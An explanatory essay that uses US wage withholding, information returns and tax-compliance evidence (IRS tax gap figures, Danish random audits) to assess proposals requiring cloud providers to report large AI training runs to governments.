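# Tax withholding as a model for having cloud providers report large AI training runs

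## The two reporting problems and the argument that links them

Third-party reporting means that the law requires one party to tell the government about another's activity. The most familiar case in the United States is wages. Employers report what they paid each worker, and the worker's tax return has to match. Since 2023, researchers in AI governance have proposed a similar duty for cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing capacity. Providers would have to tell the government when a customer trains a very large AI model. The success of wage reporting is a reason to expect the AI version to work only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

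### A wage earner and a sole proprietor

Suppose two people each earn $60,000 in a year, and one is a nurse on a hospital's payroll. The hospital uses withholding, which means it keeps back part of every paycheck and sends it to the government as the nurse's income tax. After the year ends, it also files an information return, a form on which a third party tells the tax authority what it paid a named person. For wages, this is the W-2, and the nurse gets a copy. By the time the nurse files a tax return, the government already has a figure to compare with it.

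The other is a self-employed carpenter, in tax terms a sole proprietor, meaning the only owner of an unincorporated business. The carpenter adds up what customers paid, subtracts business costs and reports the difference. Nobody withholds tax from the payments, and a family that hires a carpenter to redo its kitchen does not normally file a form about it. Third parties report only a portion of sole proprietors' income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2007), a report by the audit office of Congress. For the rest, the IRS has only the carpenter's own statement.

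GAO's *Sole Proprietor Compliance* (2023) estimates that underreporting by sole proprietors leaves about $80 billion of tax unpaid each year. Not all of that is cheating, since experts GAO surveyed said that sole proprietors may find the tax guidance too technical and may be confused by income from online platforms. The nurse's tax is easier to work out, and the tax authority also knows more about the nurse's income, so it is harder to tell which of the two explains an accurate return.

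### Training runs, FLOP and cloud providers

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers. To train the model, software feeds it data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the numbers to reduce that error, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. A training run is the computation that produces a model or a major stage of one.

Training consists of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of FLOP it uses. Writers on the subject use the word "compute" for both this total and the speed of processing. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, defines compute as processing power, in computations per second. Multiplying that speed by the time gives the size of the run. If a developer runs 25,000 specialised AI chips for 90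 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is about 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Twice as many chips would finish in half the time, but the size of the run would be the same.

Few organisations can buy chips in such numbers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that the upfront cost of a data center and the savings that come with scale lead many developers to rent instead. A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, is a company that rents computing capacity to customers who choose what to run on it. A website where people chat with a finished model is not a cloud provider in this sense, because its users do not choose what the computers run.

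Heim and colleagues prefer the broader term "compute provider", which also covers companies such as Meta that build data centers mainly for themselves. They have good reason to, since they do not want a technology company to escape its duties by calling its computing "internal". The comparison with tax, however, requires separating developers that rent computers from those that train models on their own (self-provision, for short). A developer that self-provisions has no outside provider to report it, and a report from its own data center division would resemble the carpenter's return more than the nurse's W-2. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 made a similar distinction. Lu notes that its definition of a training run required a deal between the developer and a compute provider, so, read literally, a company training on its own machines has no training run.

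The leading AI developers include both kinds. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of companies that own enormous numbers of chips.

### Why governments want to know, and whom they ask

Governments care about large training runs because the size of a run is a rough early sign of what the resulting model may be able to do, including worrying things such as helping with cyberattacks. A tax authority wants the wage figure because the tax is a share of it, whereas a regulator wants the FLOP figure as a stand-in for the model's capabilities, which are much harder to measure.

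Computing power has practical advantages as a stand-in. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that advanced models need huge amounts of it, that the chips sit in large physical facilities, that a government can restrict access to them, and that only a few companies have enough of them. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and hard to see. Heim and colleagues add that officials could use the records to follow where the technology is heading, connect heavy computing use to a real organisation, and work out after an incident who had been running what. A government that hears of a training run while it is still under way can also ask questions before anyone has released the model.

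Self-reporting, in which developers tell the government about their own models, is the default in AI law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes those laws in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which mostly consist of information that developers write about themselves.

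The default has exceptions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule that since November 2026 has required licences for certain data centers that supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the White House has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor hired by the developer is a third party in a sense, but is closer to the carpenter's accountant than to the nurse's employer.

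Heim and colleagues object to self-reporting because developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also holds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Both objections apply even if no developer has lied. An official with only the developer's report has nothing to check it against, and the same is true of the carpenter's tax return.

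Self-reporting also misses developers who never file, and in the long run this weakness may matter more. A regulator who doubts a well-known AI company's filing can at least contact the company, but has no way to contact a developer nobody knows about. There are so few frontier developers that, if the government only had to check the well-known ones, it might do better to send inspectors and leave the cloud providers alone. Reports from providers would add the most when a developer has never filed.

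### From bank checks to wage reports

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed the idea of using cloud providers in this way from banking, not tax. Know-your-customer rules require a provider to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Banks make these checks because money launderers need bank accounts, which makes banks a chokepoint, meaning a point that most of the regulated activity must pass through and that few organisations control. Egan and Heim wanted cloud providers to check their customers, keep records and report to the government any customer that matched a high-risk profile. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that providers also report large-scale use of computing, reasoning that most AI development takes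 place on rented chips.

Later work has mostly used the same kinds of precedents. Heim and colleagues point to airlines that verify passengers, telecommunications companies that retain data and banks that look for illicit money. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up the bank comparison and identifies its main limit, which is that developers computing on their own premises use no intermediary.

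In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish the taxpayer, who owes a tax, from the remitter, who hands it over, and suggest that a data center operator could collect an AI tax from its users. They are concerned with revenue, redistribution and the cost of AI's harms, and the operator in their example passes on money rather than information about training runs.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) comes closest to linking the two problems. It proposes a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes when people use it. Because an AI company would have a reason to understate its tokens, the cloud provider would keep its own count, and the tax authority could compare the two. Tax officials call this matching, and they do the same with the nurse's return. But the tax would apply to the use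 of finished models. The paper does not consider whether a government could learn of training runs the same way, or what to expect if it tried, given the history of wage reporting.

No published work appears to address that question, so this comparison draws on two literatures that seldom refer to each other. Tax is a useful comparison because people with enough income file returns, and the IRS can estimate how accurately they report income that a third party also reports and income that nobody else reports. With the bank precedent, there is little to check a bank's reports against, because money launderers don't file a return.

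Tax withholding has no ready equivalent in cloud computing. A cloud provider doesn't hold any of its customer's tax, so it has nothing to withhold, and its report would correspond only to the W-2. The closest parallel is an arrangement that the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes, in which developers notify a government before they train a highly capable model, and providers withhold access to large-scale computing until they have verified the notification.

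### The argument in six premises

In the argument below for extending the mechanism from wages to computing, a "reporting third party" is anyone the law requires to report someone else's activity. For wages, this is the employer, and for computing, it is the cloud provider.

1. Wage earners comply with tax law mainly because a third party has a duty to report their pay, and only secondarily because they are honest.
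2. That duty works because the reporting third party is separate from the person it reports on, keeps the records anyway and gains little by lying.
3. Cloud providers stand in the same position toward frontier developers.
4. Cloud providers can measure what they would have to report.
5. The law can oblige them to report it.
6. The developers who escape the provider are few, harmless or detectable by other means.

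If all six hold, requiring cloud providers to report large training runs to governments should work roughly as dependably as requiring employers to report wages on the W-2.

The argument assumes that third-party reporting causes people to report more honestly. Nurses may report their income more accurately than self-employed carpenters because the hospital files a form, but also because a wage is a single number while a business profit has to be calculated, or because different sorts of people go into business for themselves. The more these other explanations account for, the less a government should expect from adding a third party somewhere else. Provider reporting might still be a good idea, but it would have to be justified without relying on evidence from taxes.

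Requiring a third party to report is not always enough. A family firm that pays a cousin in cash is legally an employer like any other, but it is hardly separate from the worker, may keep no record of the payment and saves money by not reporting it. Whether the model suits cloud providers therefore depends on their independence, records and incentives. They keep usage records because they need them to bill large customers. But a frontier developer can be among a provider's most valuable customers, and some of the largest providers belong to companies that also build frontier models.

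At first sight, the two cases differ most in measurement. The hospital knows exactly what it paid the nurse. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it would have to report what the chips were doing. To find out, it would have to rely on workload classification, which means inferring from usage data whether rented computers are training a model, running a finished one or doing something else. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably do this with information they mostly already have. But a customer who wanted to avoid a report would have a strong incentive to make the inference harder.

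The legal premise depends on how much the provider has to disclose. Lu thinks a US government could probably require objective figures, such as the processing power used or the length of a run, but that demands for a customer's encrypted data would run into constitutional protections for privacy and speech. So the easier it is to measure a run from the outside, the more likely the reporting duty is to survive a court challenge. Separately, a government may not have authority over a provider in another country.

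No provider reports developers who own their computers, rent them abroad, or train models too small to reach the reporting threshold, the size at which the duty begins. Others might split one large run among several providers so that each sees only a small piece, much as people split bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. The premise allows a different answer for each group. A university laboratory may be harmless, for example, while a technology giant with its own data centers is hard to overlook. Cheap, capable models that anyone can download pose a further problem, because people can run and adapt them without a large cloud provider. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports the argument that such models have made control through chokepoints partly obsolete.

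Tax authorities tolerate a lot of noncompliance. The IRS (2024) estimates that about 85 percent of US federal tax is paid voluntarily and on time. The government can run on that, because a carpenter who hides $10,000 of income costs it only the tax on that amount. Missing one training run in seven could matter much more. If the reason for monitoring runs is that a single model could do serious harm, the missed run could be the one that produces that model.

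## How wage withholding and information returns work

By the time a nurse fills in a tax return, the government normally already has the tax on the nurse's wages, because the hospital has sent it in throughout the year. Withholding, reporting and matching are separate jobs, though people often call all three "withholding". Withholding collects money, reporting informs the government, and matching detects differences between two reports. Congress has at various times required payers to withhold tax without reporting, or only to report.

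### A year of paychecks

When the hospital hires the nurse, it records a name and Social Security number and asks for a Form W-4, which describes the nurse's circumstances for tax purposes. According to the IRS's guide for employers, *Publication 15*, the hospital can check the name and number against Social Security Administration (SSA) records, and a large employer can submit up to 250,000 employees at once. The check matters because without a correct number the IRS could not easily match the hospital's reports to the nurse's return.

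On the W-4, an employee gives a filing status (single or married, for example) and can list other jobs, tax credits, other income and deductions. The nurse's own statements therefore affect how much the hospital withholds. An employee who submits a false form risks a $500 penalty. The damage from a false form is limited because the W-4 changes how much tax the nurse pays during the year but not how much the nurse owes for it. If a new employee never hands in the form, the employer has to treat that person as single with no adjustments, under the rules in the IRS's *Publication 15-T*, which contains the withholding tables.

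Suppose the nurse is single, has no other job and claims no adjustments, and that the hospital pays twice a month. Each of the 24 paychecks is $2,500 before tax. To find the income tax to withhold in 2026, the hospital's payroll software multiplies the paycheck by 24, which gives $60,000, and subtracts a standard $8,600, which leaves $51,400. It then looks up that amount in the table for single people, where the tax is $1,240 plus 12 percent of everything above $19,900, and divides by 24 again:

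($1,240 + 0.12 × ($51,400 − $19,900)) ÷ 24 = $5,020 ÷ 24 = $209.17

The hospital also withholds 6.2 percent of the nurse's pay for Social Security and 1.45 percent for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. It then pays the same two percentages again out of its own money. Leaving aside state taxes and deductions such as health insurance, the nurse's pay divides up like this:

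| | Each payday | Each quarter | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | $2,500.00 | $15,000.00 | $60,000.00 |
| Income tax withheld | $209.17 | $1,255.02 | $5,020.08 |
| Nurse's Social Security and Medicare | $191.25 | $1,147.50 | $4,590.00 |
| Paid to the nurse | $2,099.58 | $12,597.48 | $50,389.92 |
| Hospital's own Social Security and Medicare | $191.25 | $1,147.50 | $4,590.00 |
| Total sent to the government | $591.67 | $3,550.02 | $14,200.08 |

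The hospital has to deposit the money soon. A small employer that had no more than $50,000 of these taxes in an earlier 12-month period deposits each month's tax by the 15th of the next month. Larger employers have a few days after each payday. An employer that accumulates $100,000 or more in a single day must deposit it by the next business day. A hospital with 170 employees earning the same as the nurse would just pass that threshold every payday. If it paid them on Thursday, October 15, 2026, the deposit would be due on Friday.

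Every quarter the hospital files Form 941, which covers the whole payroll and does not name the nurse. Following the IRS's *Instructions for Form 941*, the hospital enters its total deposits for the quarter and works out a balance due or an overpayment. The IRS can use the form to check within months whether the hospital has deposited as much as it says it owed, instead of waiting for 170 people to file their returns.

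The hospital reports its employees by name at the end of January, when it prepares a W-2 for each one showing the year's wages and the tax withheld. It sends one copy to the employee and another to the Social Security Administration, which shares the information with the IRS. The hospital also has to reconcile the W-2s with its four quarterly forms. If the quarterly forms showed $10 million in wages and the W-2s added up to $12 million, the government would have reason to question the hospital before looking at any employee's tax return.

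The nurse then files a return and pays or gets back any difference. A single person's first $16,100 of income is tax-free in 2026, so the nurse has $43,900 of taxable income and owes $5,020, almost exactly what the hospital has already paid. The amounts often match less closely. If the nurse had started work on July 1, the hospital would still have calculated the withholding on each paycheck as if the job had lasted all year. It would have withheld about $2,510 on $30,000 of wages, although the tax on that income is only $1,420, and the nurse would have to file a return to get the other $1,090 back. If the nurse had instead worked all year and also earned $1,500 of bank interest, the nurse would still owe $180, because banks normally withhold nothing from interest.

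If the nurse cheats by reporting wages of $50,000, the tax would be $3,820 and the nurse would claim a refund of $1,200. But the IRS already has the withheld money and a W-2 from the hospital showing a different wage figure. The nurse therefore has to ask the government to pay out $1,200 despite the mismatch, while a dishonest carpenter only has to keep money that is already in the bank.

### When the employer keeps the money

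Under withholding, some of the temptation to spend tax money moves from the worker to the employer. On every payday, the hospital with 170 such employees holds about $68,000 of their money that it owes to the government. If the hospital is short of cash, it may be tempted to pay its suppliers first and hope to make up the difference next month.

The law therefore makes the hospital liable for the tax whether or not it withheld it. On a $100,000 deposit, the hospital would owe a penalty of $2,000 if it was up to five days late, $5,000 if it was up to 15 days late and $10,000 after that. The penalty reaches $15,000 if the deposit is still unpaid more than 10 days after the first IRS notice. The hospital generally keeps these duties even if it hires a payroll company, so it still owes any deposit the company fails to make.

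All of these penalties fall on the business, so they may do little to deter one that is about to fail. The trust fund recovery penalty is meant for that case. The IRS calls the withheld income tax and the workers' share of Social Security and Medicare "trust fund taxes" because employees trust their employer to pass them on. If the IRS can't immediately collect these taxes from the business, it can demand the full unpaid amount from the people who were responsible for paying it and willfully did not.

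A "responsible" person can be a company officer, a bookkeeper, an outside accountant, a volunteer on a charity's board, or anyone else with the authority to decide which bills get paid. Acting "willfully" includes ignoring an obvious risk that the tax was going unpaid. A finance director who used one payday's withholding to pay the electricity bill could personally owe the whole $68,000. Managers are not normally liable for a company's debts, so this personal liability gives them an unusually strong reason to make the deposit.

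An employer might instead try to avoid the system by calling the nurse an independent contractor. If the IRS disagrees, the employer can owe the tax it should have withheld, and the amount depends partly on whether it filed the information return for a contractor. If the mistake was unintentional, an employer that filed the return owes a reduced amount for the income tax and the worker's share of the other taxes, which comes to $1,818 on $60,000 of pay. An employer that did not file it owes double, or $3,636. Either way, the employer also owes its own full share of the other taxes.

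### A payment with nothing withheld

Now suppose the hospital pays the carpenter $5,000 to build cabinets for a waiting room. The carpenter is not an employee, because the hospital is buying finished cabinets and has no right to control the details of how the carpenter builds them. The hospital withholds nothing from the payment.

The hospital does have to report the payment. Before paying, it asks the carpenter for a taxpayer identification number, usually on Form W-9. For a sole proprietor, this can be a Social Security number. After the year ends, the hospital files Form 1099-NEC, the information return for contractors' pay, and sends the carpenter a copy. This requirement applies to payments of $2,000 or more in 2026, up from $600 the year before. It covers only payments made in the course of a business, so the family with the new kitchen files nothing.

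The IRS runs an automated underreporter program that compares forms like this one with tax returns. If the carpenter's return leaves out income that appears on a 1099, the program can flag the difference, and an IRS employee may review it. The IRS then writes to the carpenter with the two figures and the extra tax it proposes to charge. The carpenter can agree, or explain why the form is wrong or where on the return the income appears. No auditor has to visit the workshop and go through the books, so the IRS can check far more people this way than it could audit. But the letter may arrive a year or more after the carpenter was paid, and the carpenter may have spent the money by then.

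Matching also works less well for the carpenter than for the nurse. The W-2 covers everything the nurse earned at the hospital, so the nurse's return should show the same amount. The carpenter's 1099 covers only one job. If the carpenter collected $90,000 from customers and reports $70,000, a $5,000 form from the hospital will not reveal the missing $20,000, because the carpenter has already reported more than the forms show. The 1099 sets only a minimum for the income the carpenter can safely report. It also leaves out what the carpenter spent on wood and tools, which reduces the taxable profit.

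The form is more useful if the carpenter files no return, because it still gives the IRS the name of someone who received $5,000 and may owe tax.

Everything so far depends on the hospital knowing who the carpenter is. If the carpenter will not provide a correct taxpayer number, the hospital generally has to send 24 percent of the payment to the government, which is called backup withholding. On the $5,000 payment this would be $1,200, which the carpenter could claim as a credit only by filing a return. Backup withholding also applies to many other kinds of payment, including interest, dividends, rents and royalties, but not to wages. Payments to foreigners have their own withholding rules.

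Backup withholding is better understood as pressure on people to identify themselves than as a way to raise money. A carpenter who gives the hospital a taxpayer number receives the full $5,000 now, while one who refuses receives $3,800. The IRS can also order a bank to start backup withholding on a customer who has repeatedly failed to report interest or dividends, so a mismatch in one year leads to withholding in later years. A cloud provider could apply similar pressure by refusing to rent chips to customers who won't identify themselves.

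Although the W-2 is the more successful form, the contractor's 1099 is in one respect a better model for cloud reporting. The hospital files both forms, but it also withholds tax from the wages it reports on a W-2. A cloud provider would report a training run without withholding anything, as the hospital does with a 1099.

### From collection to information, 1913 to 1917

American lawmakers have been adding and removing parts of this system since the Civil War. *From Contested Concept to Cornerstone of Administrative Practice* (Mehrotra, 2016) describes how the income tax of the 1860s required railroads and certain other companies to withhold tax from the interest and dividends they paid, for some years at a flat 5 percent. Because the rate was the same for every investor, the government could collect the tax without a list of names. An 1894 income tax law required private employers to report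 the name, address and salary of anyone they paid more than $4,000, but did not require them to withhold tax. The Supreme Court struck that law down in 1895, before the government had enforced it.

In 1913, after a constitutional amendment allowed it, Congress passed a permanent income tax and tried withholding and reporting together. Anyone who paid a person more than $3,000 in salary, interest or other fixed income had to withhold the basic tax of 1 percent, a method known as "stoppage at the source". Within weeks, the Treasury also required the companies and banks that handled interest payments to send in certificates identifying the owners of the bonds. Garrard Glenn, a New York lawyer, observed that the government would collect the tax and also know "whom it is taxing".

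Oscar Underwood, one of the law's sponsors, made the main argument for the system in Congress. He said collection at the source suited the United States better than Europe because so much American business went through corporations, and he expected the system to work "almost automatically". Recent work on AI and computing contains similar arguments, and in the language of compute governance the corporations were a chokepoint.

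Mehrotra reports that lawmakers had expected withholding to bring in two-thirds of income tax revenue, while economists looking back put its share at less than a quarter. The records are poor, and even those estimates may be too high. Companies complained about doing the government's work without pay. Mortimer Schiff, a New York banker who said he was inclined to favor the income tax, wrote in 1915 that some railroads had doubled their clerical departments to keep up. He wanted payers to send the government information and leave recipients to pay their own tax.

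The Treasury came to agree, and in 1917 Congress abolished withholding but kept the reports, under the name "information at the source". The legal scholar Anuj Desai has stressed how easily Congress gave withholding up, which could suggest that the idea of using companies to enforce the tax had been defeated. Mehrotra objects that this overlooks the reporting, which survived. Companies went on reporting throughout the First World War, while the top tax rate rose from 7 percent to 77 percent and the share of the labor force paying income tax rose to nearly 20 percent. Mehrotra has the stronger case on whether reporting could survive without withholding, since it did so for 26 years. It is much harder to know how honest people were on their returns in those years, and he offers no estimate.

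### The return of wage withholding in 1943

Withholding returned through Social Security. The 1935 law that created the program required employers to deduct workers' contributions from their wages, which meant organising deductions for more than 30 million people at about 3.5 million employers. A Treasury official optimistically thought this would require "little more" of employers than they were already doing, though their existing reports were mostly about people with high incomes. The deductions gave employers several years of practice before Congress required them to withhold income tax as well.

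The war then turned the income tax from a tax on the well-off into one that most workers paid. *Evolution of Federal Income Tax Withholding* (Twight, 1995) quotes Treasury testimony that the government had never received 8 million individual returns in a year before 1941 and expected 35 million taxable ones in 1943. Under the old rules, people paid tax on each year's income the following year, starting on March 15. Someone with a good salary could plan for that, but a factory worker who had never paid income tax might have spent the money by March.

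In 1942 Congress passed the Victory Tax, a 5 percent tax on income above $624 that employers withheld from wages. In June 1943 it passed the Current Tax Payment Act, which extended withholding to the ordinary income tax on wages. Without some relief, workers would have had to pay tax on both their 1942 and 1943 income in the same year. Beardsley Ruml, the chairman of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, had proposed canceling a year's tax to avoid this. The act canceled 75 percent of one year's tax for most people, generally the year with the smaller bill.

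Twight regards all this as a deception. She argues that officials presented withholding as a convenience for taxpayers but privately valued it because people resist a tax less when they never see the money. She also thinks the canceled tax did a lot to win the public over. In polls in early 1942, only about half of respondents supported withholding, but after Ruml's plan became widely known, 65 to 79 percent did. Twight strongly opposes withholding, and the policy could have been both convenient for workers and profitable for the Treasury. But the testimony she quotes is useful whatever the officials' motives were. One official told the Senate that the government needed collection at the source to get money from people who would not otherwise report any income.

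If that official was right, information returns alone were not enough for the new mass income tax. This tells us little about how well reporting works in general, because employers had mostly been reporting on higher earners, and the government was now trying to reach tens of millions of people who had never filed a return, in the middle of a war. It had no time to find out what reporting on all ordinary workers would have achieved without withholding. Since 1943, nearly all wages have been subject to both reporting and withholding, so it is hard to tell from wages alone how much compliance comes from reporting.

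### The fight over interest and dividends

Unlike with wages, Congress did not require withholding on interest and dividends. In 1962 it only expanded reporting, so that banks and companies told the IRS whom they had paid and how much. Around 1980 the Carter administration proposed adding withholding, arguing that people reported this income less reliably than wages. The House voted 404 to 4 against even studying the idea.

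Two years later, Congress passed withholding on interest and dividends anyway, as part of a large package to reduce the budget deficit. The Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act, signed in September 1982, required payers to withhold 10 percent starting in July 1983, with exemptions for some poor and elderly people. The House never voted separately on the withholding provision. President Reagan supported it, and his allies in Congress presented it as a way to collect money from people who were already evading tax, which was more appealing than raising taxes on everyone else.

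The banks had already complained to Congress, as Twight recounts, that the government wanted the financial industry to "do their harassing for them". They now urged their customers to write to Congress to oppose withholding, and an enormous amount of mail arrived. Many savers seem to have thought that withholding was a new tax, although it would only have collected part of an existing one earlier. Savers would have lost the interest on the money withheld, but for most of them the amount would have been small.

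Congress repealed the withholding requirement on August 5, 1983, about a month after withholding was supposed to begin. It replaced the requirement with more reporting and a 20 percent backup withholding rate for certain people who did not comply. That rate is now 24 percent, which the carpenter would face. As in 1917, payers defeated a requirement to collect tax and had to report information instead. Two episodes are limited evidence, and businesses have objected to reporting too, but the episodes suggest that a reporting duty for cloud providers would be easier to keep in place than one that also required them to hold something back from their customers.

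The nurse's bank still follows the 1983 settlement. It reports the $1,500 of interest to the IRS and pays the nurse the full amount. The nurse is expected to report the interest on a tax return and pay the $180 of tax.

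## How far the payer's duty explains tax compliance

The nurse will probably report the $1,500 of bank interest, either out of honesty or because the bank has already told the IRS. The argument's first premise is that people comply mostly because payers have already reported their income.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the carpenter is thinking of leaving out some cash jobs that carry $2,000 of tax. If the IRS never finds out, the carpenter is $2,000 better off. If it does, the carpenter has to pay the $2,000 after all, plus a penalty of, say, 20 percent, or $400. At a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected gain is

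0.95 × $2,000 − 0.05 × $400 = $1,880

Economists have built on this calculation since Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published a model of tax evasion in 1972. Let p be the probability of detection and θ (theta) the penalty as a share of the evaded tax. For each dollar of tax evaded, the taxpayer gains a dollar with probability 1 − p and loses θ dollars with probability p, so the expected gain is

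(1 − p) − pθ = 1 − p(1 + θ)

Evasion therefore pays on average whenever p(1 + θ) is below 1. With a 20 percent penalty, the chance of detection has to be above about 83 percent to deter someone who cares only about the money. With a 5 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be 19 times the tax.

No tax authority audits close to 83 percent of returns. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Danish agency audits about 4.2 percent of individual returns, and the American rate is lower. If the probability of detection, p, were no higher than the audit rate, almost everyone would gain by cheating, but most people don't cheat. Many researchers concluded that people pay out of guilt, patriotism or respect for social norms. If they are right, provider reporting would be much less useful.

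Kleven and colleagues think the audit rate is the wrong number to use for p. Matching can catch understated wages without an audit, so p is close to 1 for wages and very low for the carpenter's cash. They therefore let p depend on how much a person reports. If the carpenter reports less than the $5,000 on the hospital's 1099, p is close to 1. Once he reports that much, p drops to the small chance that an auditor goes through the books.

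Hiding one more dollar now costs the carpenter in two ways, since it puts that dollar at risk and also raises the risk on every dollar already hidden. A taxpayer in this model goes on hiding income until

p(1 + θ)(1 + ε) = 1

where ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which p rises when hidden income rises by 1 percent. With p at 5 percent and θ at 20 percent, ε has to be almost 16 before the carpenter stops. The risk would hardly climb that fast from one cash job to the next, but it can at the point where hiding more means contradicting a form. A calculating taxpayer therefore reports whatever the forms cover and hides much of the rest.

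Researchers can test whether people pay tax out of honesty or fear of detection by comparing how truthfully they report income from cash jobs and from jobs with a 1099. People who pay out of honesty should be about equally truthful about both, while people who fear detection should be much more truthful about the jobs with a 1099.

Similar reasoning applies to a developer that hides a training run, although its gain is not a percentage of what it hides. If hiding the run is worth G to the developer and the fine is F, the developer can expect to gain from hiding it whenever the chance of detection, p, is below G/(G + F). Suppose a developer expects to gain $50 million from releasing a model sooner, would lose that gain if a regulator found out, and faces a fine of $10 million. It would comply only if it expected at least an 83 percent chance of detection, the same threshold as the carpenter's.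 If the chance of detection were 5 percent, the fine would have to be $950 million to make the developer comply.

### Misreporting rates in the United States

The best-known American figures come from audits of a random sample of returns for 2014 to 2016. From these, the IRS estimated a misreporting rate for each kind of income, which is understatements minus overstatements as a share of what people should have reported. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) groups the results by how much third parties report:

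| Third party's role | Examples | Misreporting rate, 2014–2016 | Projected unpaid income tax from underreporting, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, plus withholding | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| Substantial reporting only | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or no reporting | Sole proprietors' profits, farm income, rent | 55% | $179 billion |

Partnership income and capital gains fall between the last two rows and account for another $71 billion. A cloud provider would report without withholding anything, so the comparable American figure is 6 percent, not the 1 percent for wages.

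The rates are also older than the dollar figures. To project the 2022 amounts, the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) assumes that people misreported each kind of income at the same rate as in 2014 to 2016. The method therefore could not have detected a change in misreporting rates, although the IRS said when it published the projections that the growth in the tax gap reflected a larger economy and not a change in how people file or pay.

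An update to the tax gap estimates, covering 2023, was due in the fall of 2025. Barry Johnson, who was the IRS's chief data and analytics officer when it published the 2022 projections, writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS lists the update as delayed and that the agency's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reports that the update was still missing in mid-November 2026, and that the economist Paul Krugman complains nobody can now judge the effect of staff cuts. Krugman says the IRS has lost 40 percent of its information technology staff. If that has weakened matching, p may have fallen even for income that third parties report, but it would take new audits to find out whether people have noticed.

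Auditors can't find every cash payment, so the IRS uses a statistical model to estimate the income they missed and includes it in the 55 percent figure. Kleven and colleagues explain that the IRS used to multiply the evasion auditors found without the help of an information return by 3.28, a number based on a 1976 survey. The current method is different, but the adjustment still matters most for income not covered by information returns. It probably makes the estimate more realistic, but it also makes the contrast in the table depend partly on a model.

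The 55 percent is also a share of profit. Suppose the carpenter collected $90,000, spent $50,000 on wood, tools and a van, and left $20,000 of receipts off the return. That is 22 percent of the receipts but half of the $40,000 profit. Claiming $20,000 too much for the van, perhaps by mistake, would understate the profit by the same amount.

Some of the misreporting surely comes from confusion. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) estimates that the government loses between $116 billion and $304 billion a year to fraud, compared with a projected tax gap of $696 billion for 2022. The two estimates cover somewhat different things, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading, but the tax gap clearly includes more than dishonesty.

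The American table therefore cannot settle the first premise, because wage earners and sole proprietors differ in more than who reports their income.

### The Danish audits

Kleven and colleagues get closer to an answer by comparing two parts of the same person's income. They worked with the Danish tax agency on a sample of about 42,800 taxpayers, 17,764 of them self-employed. The agency chose half at random and audited the returns they filed in 2007. These audits were unannounced, went item by item, and used 21 percent of the agency's auditing resources for the year. The agency did not audit the other half, even when something on the return would normally have led to an audit.

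The agency also had the third parties' reports. The researchers could therefore split the income on each return into a part that someone else had reported and a part that only the taxpayer had reported, and calculate how much of each the taxpayer had evaded:

| | Evasion of income that a third party reported | Evasion of self-reported income |
|---|---|---|
| All income, after losses and deductions | 0.3% | 36.9% |
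| All income, before losses and deductions | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Self-employment income | 0.9% | 11.6% |

The 37 percent figure probably exaggerates the contrast. Losses and deductions nearly cancel out the self-reported income, so the researchers are dividing by a very small number. The second row doesn't have that problem, and it still shows a large difference. Only 5 percent of net income was self-reported, but it accounted for 87 percent of the evasion that the auditors detected.

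The figures for self-employment income are the most relevant to the first premise. Like the carpenter, self-employed people have business costs and no withholding, yet they reported about 99 percent of the income that a client had already reported. If they were simply less honest than other people, or worse at filling in forms, this figure should have been much lower.

Kleven and colleagues also tested whether personal characteristics predicted who had understated their income. Women and church members were somewhat less likely to have done so, and people working in small firms were more likely. Social and economic characteristics together explained about 2 percent of the variation, while information from the tax return, mainly whether a person had self-reported income and how much, explained about 17 percent. The opportunity to cheat was therefore a much better predictor than the personal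 characteristics the researchers measured, although most of the variation remained unexplained and church membership is a crude measure of honesty.

People also responded when detection seemed more likely. Those the agency had audited in 2007 reported more income the following year, and nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. In 2008 the agency wrote to some employees that it would certainly audit them, and to others that it would audit half of their group. Both letters led people to revise their reported income upward, and the letter about a certain audit had the larger effect.

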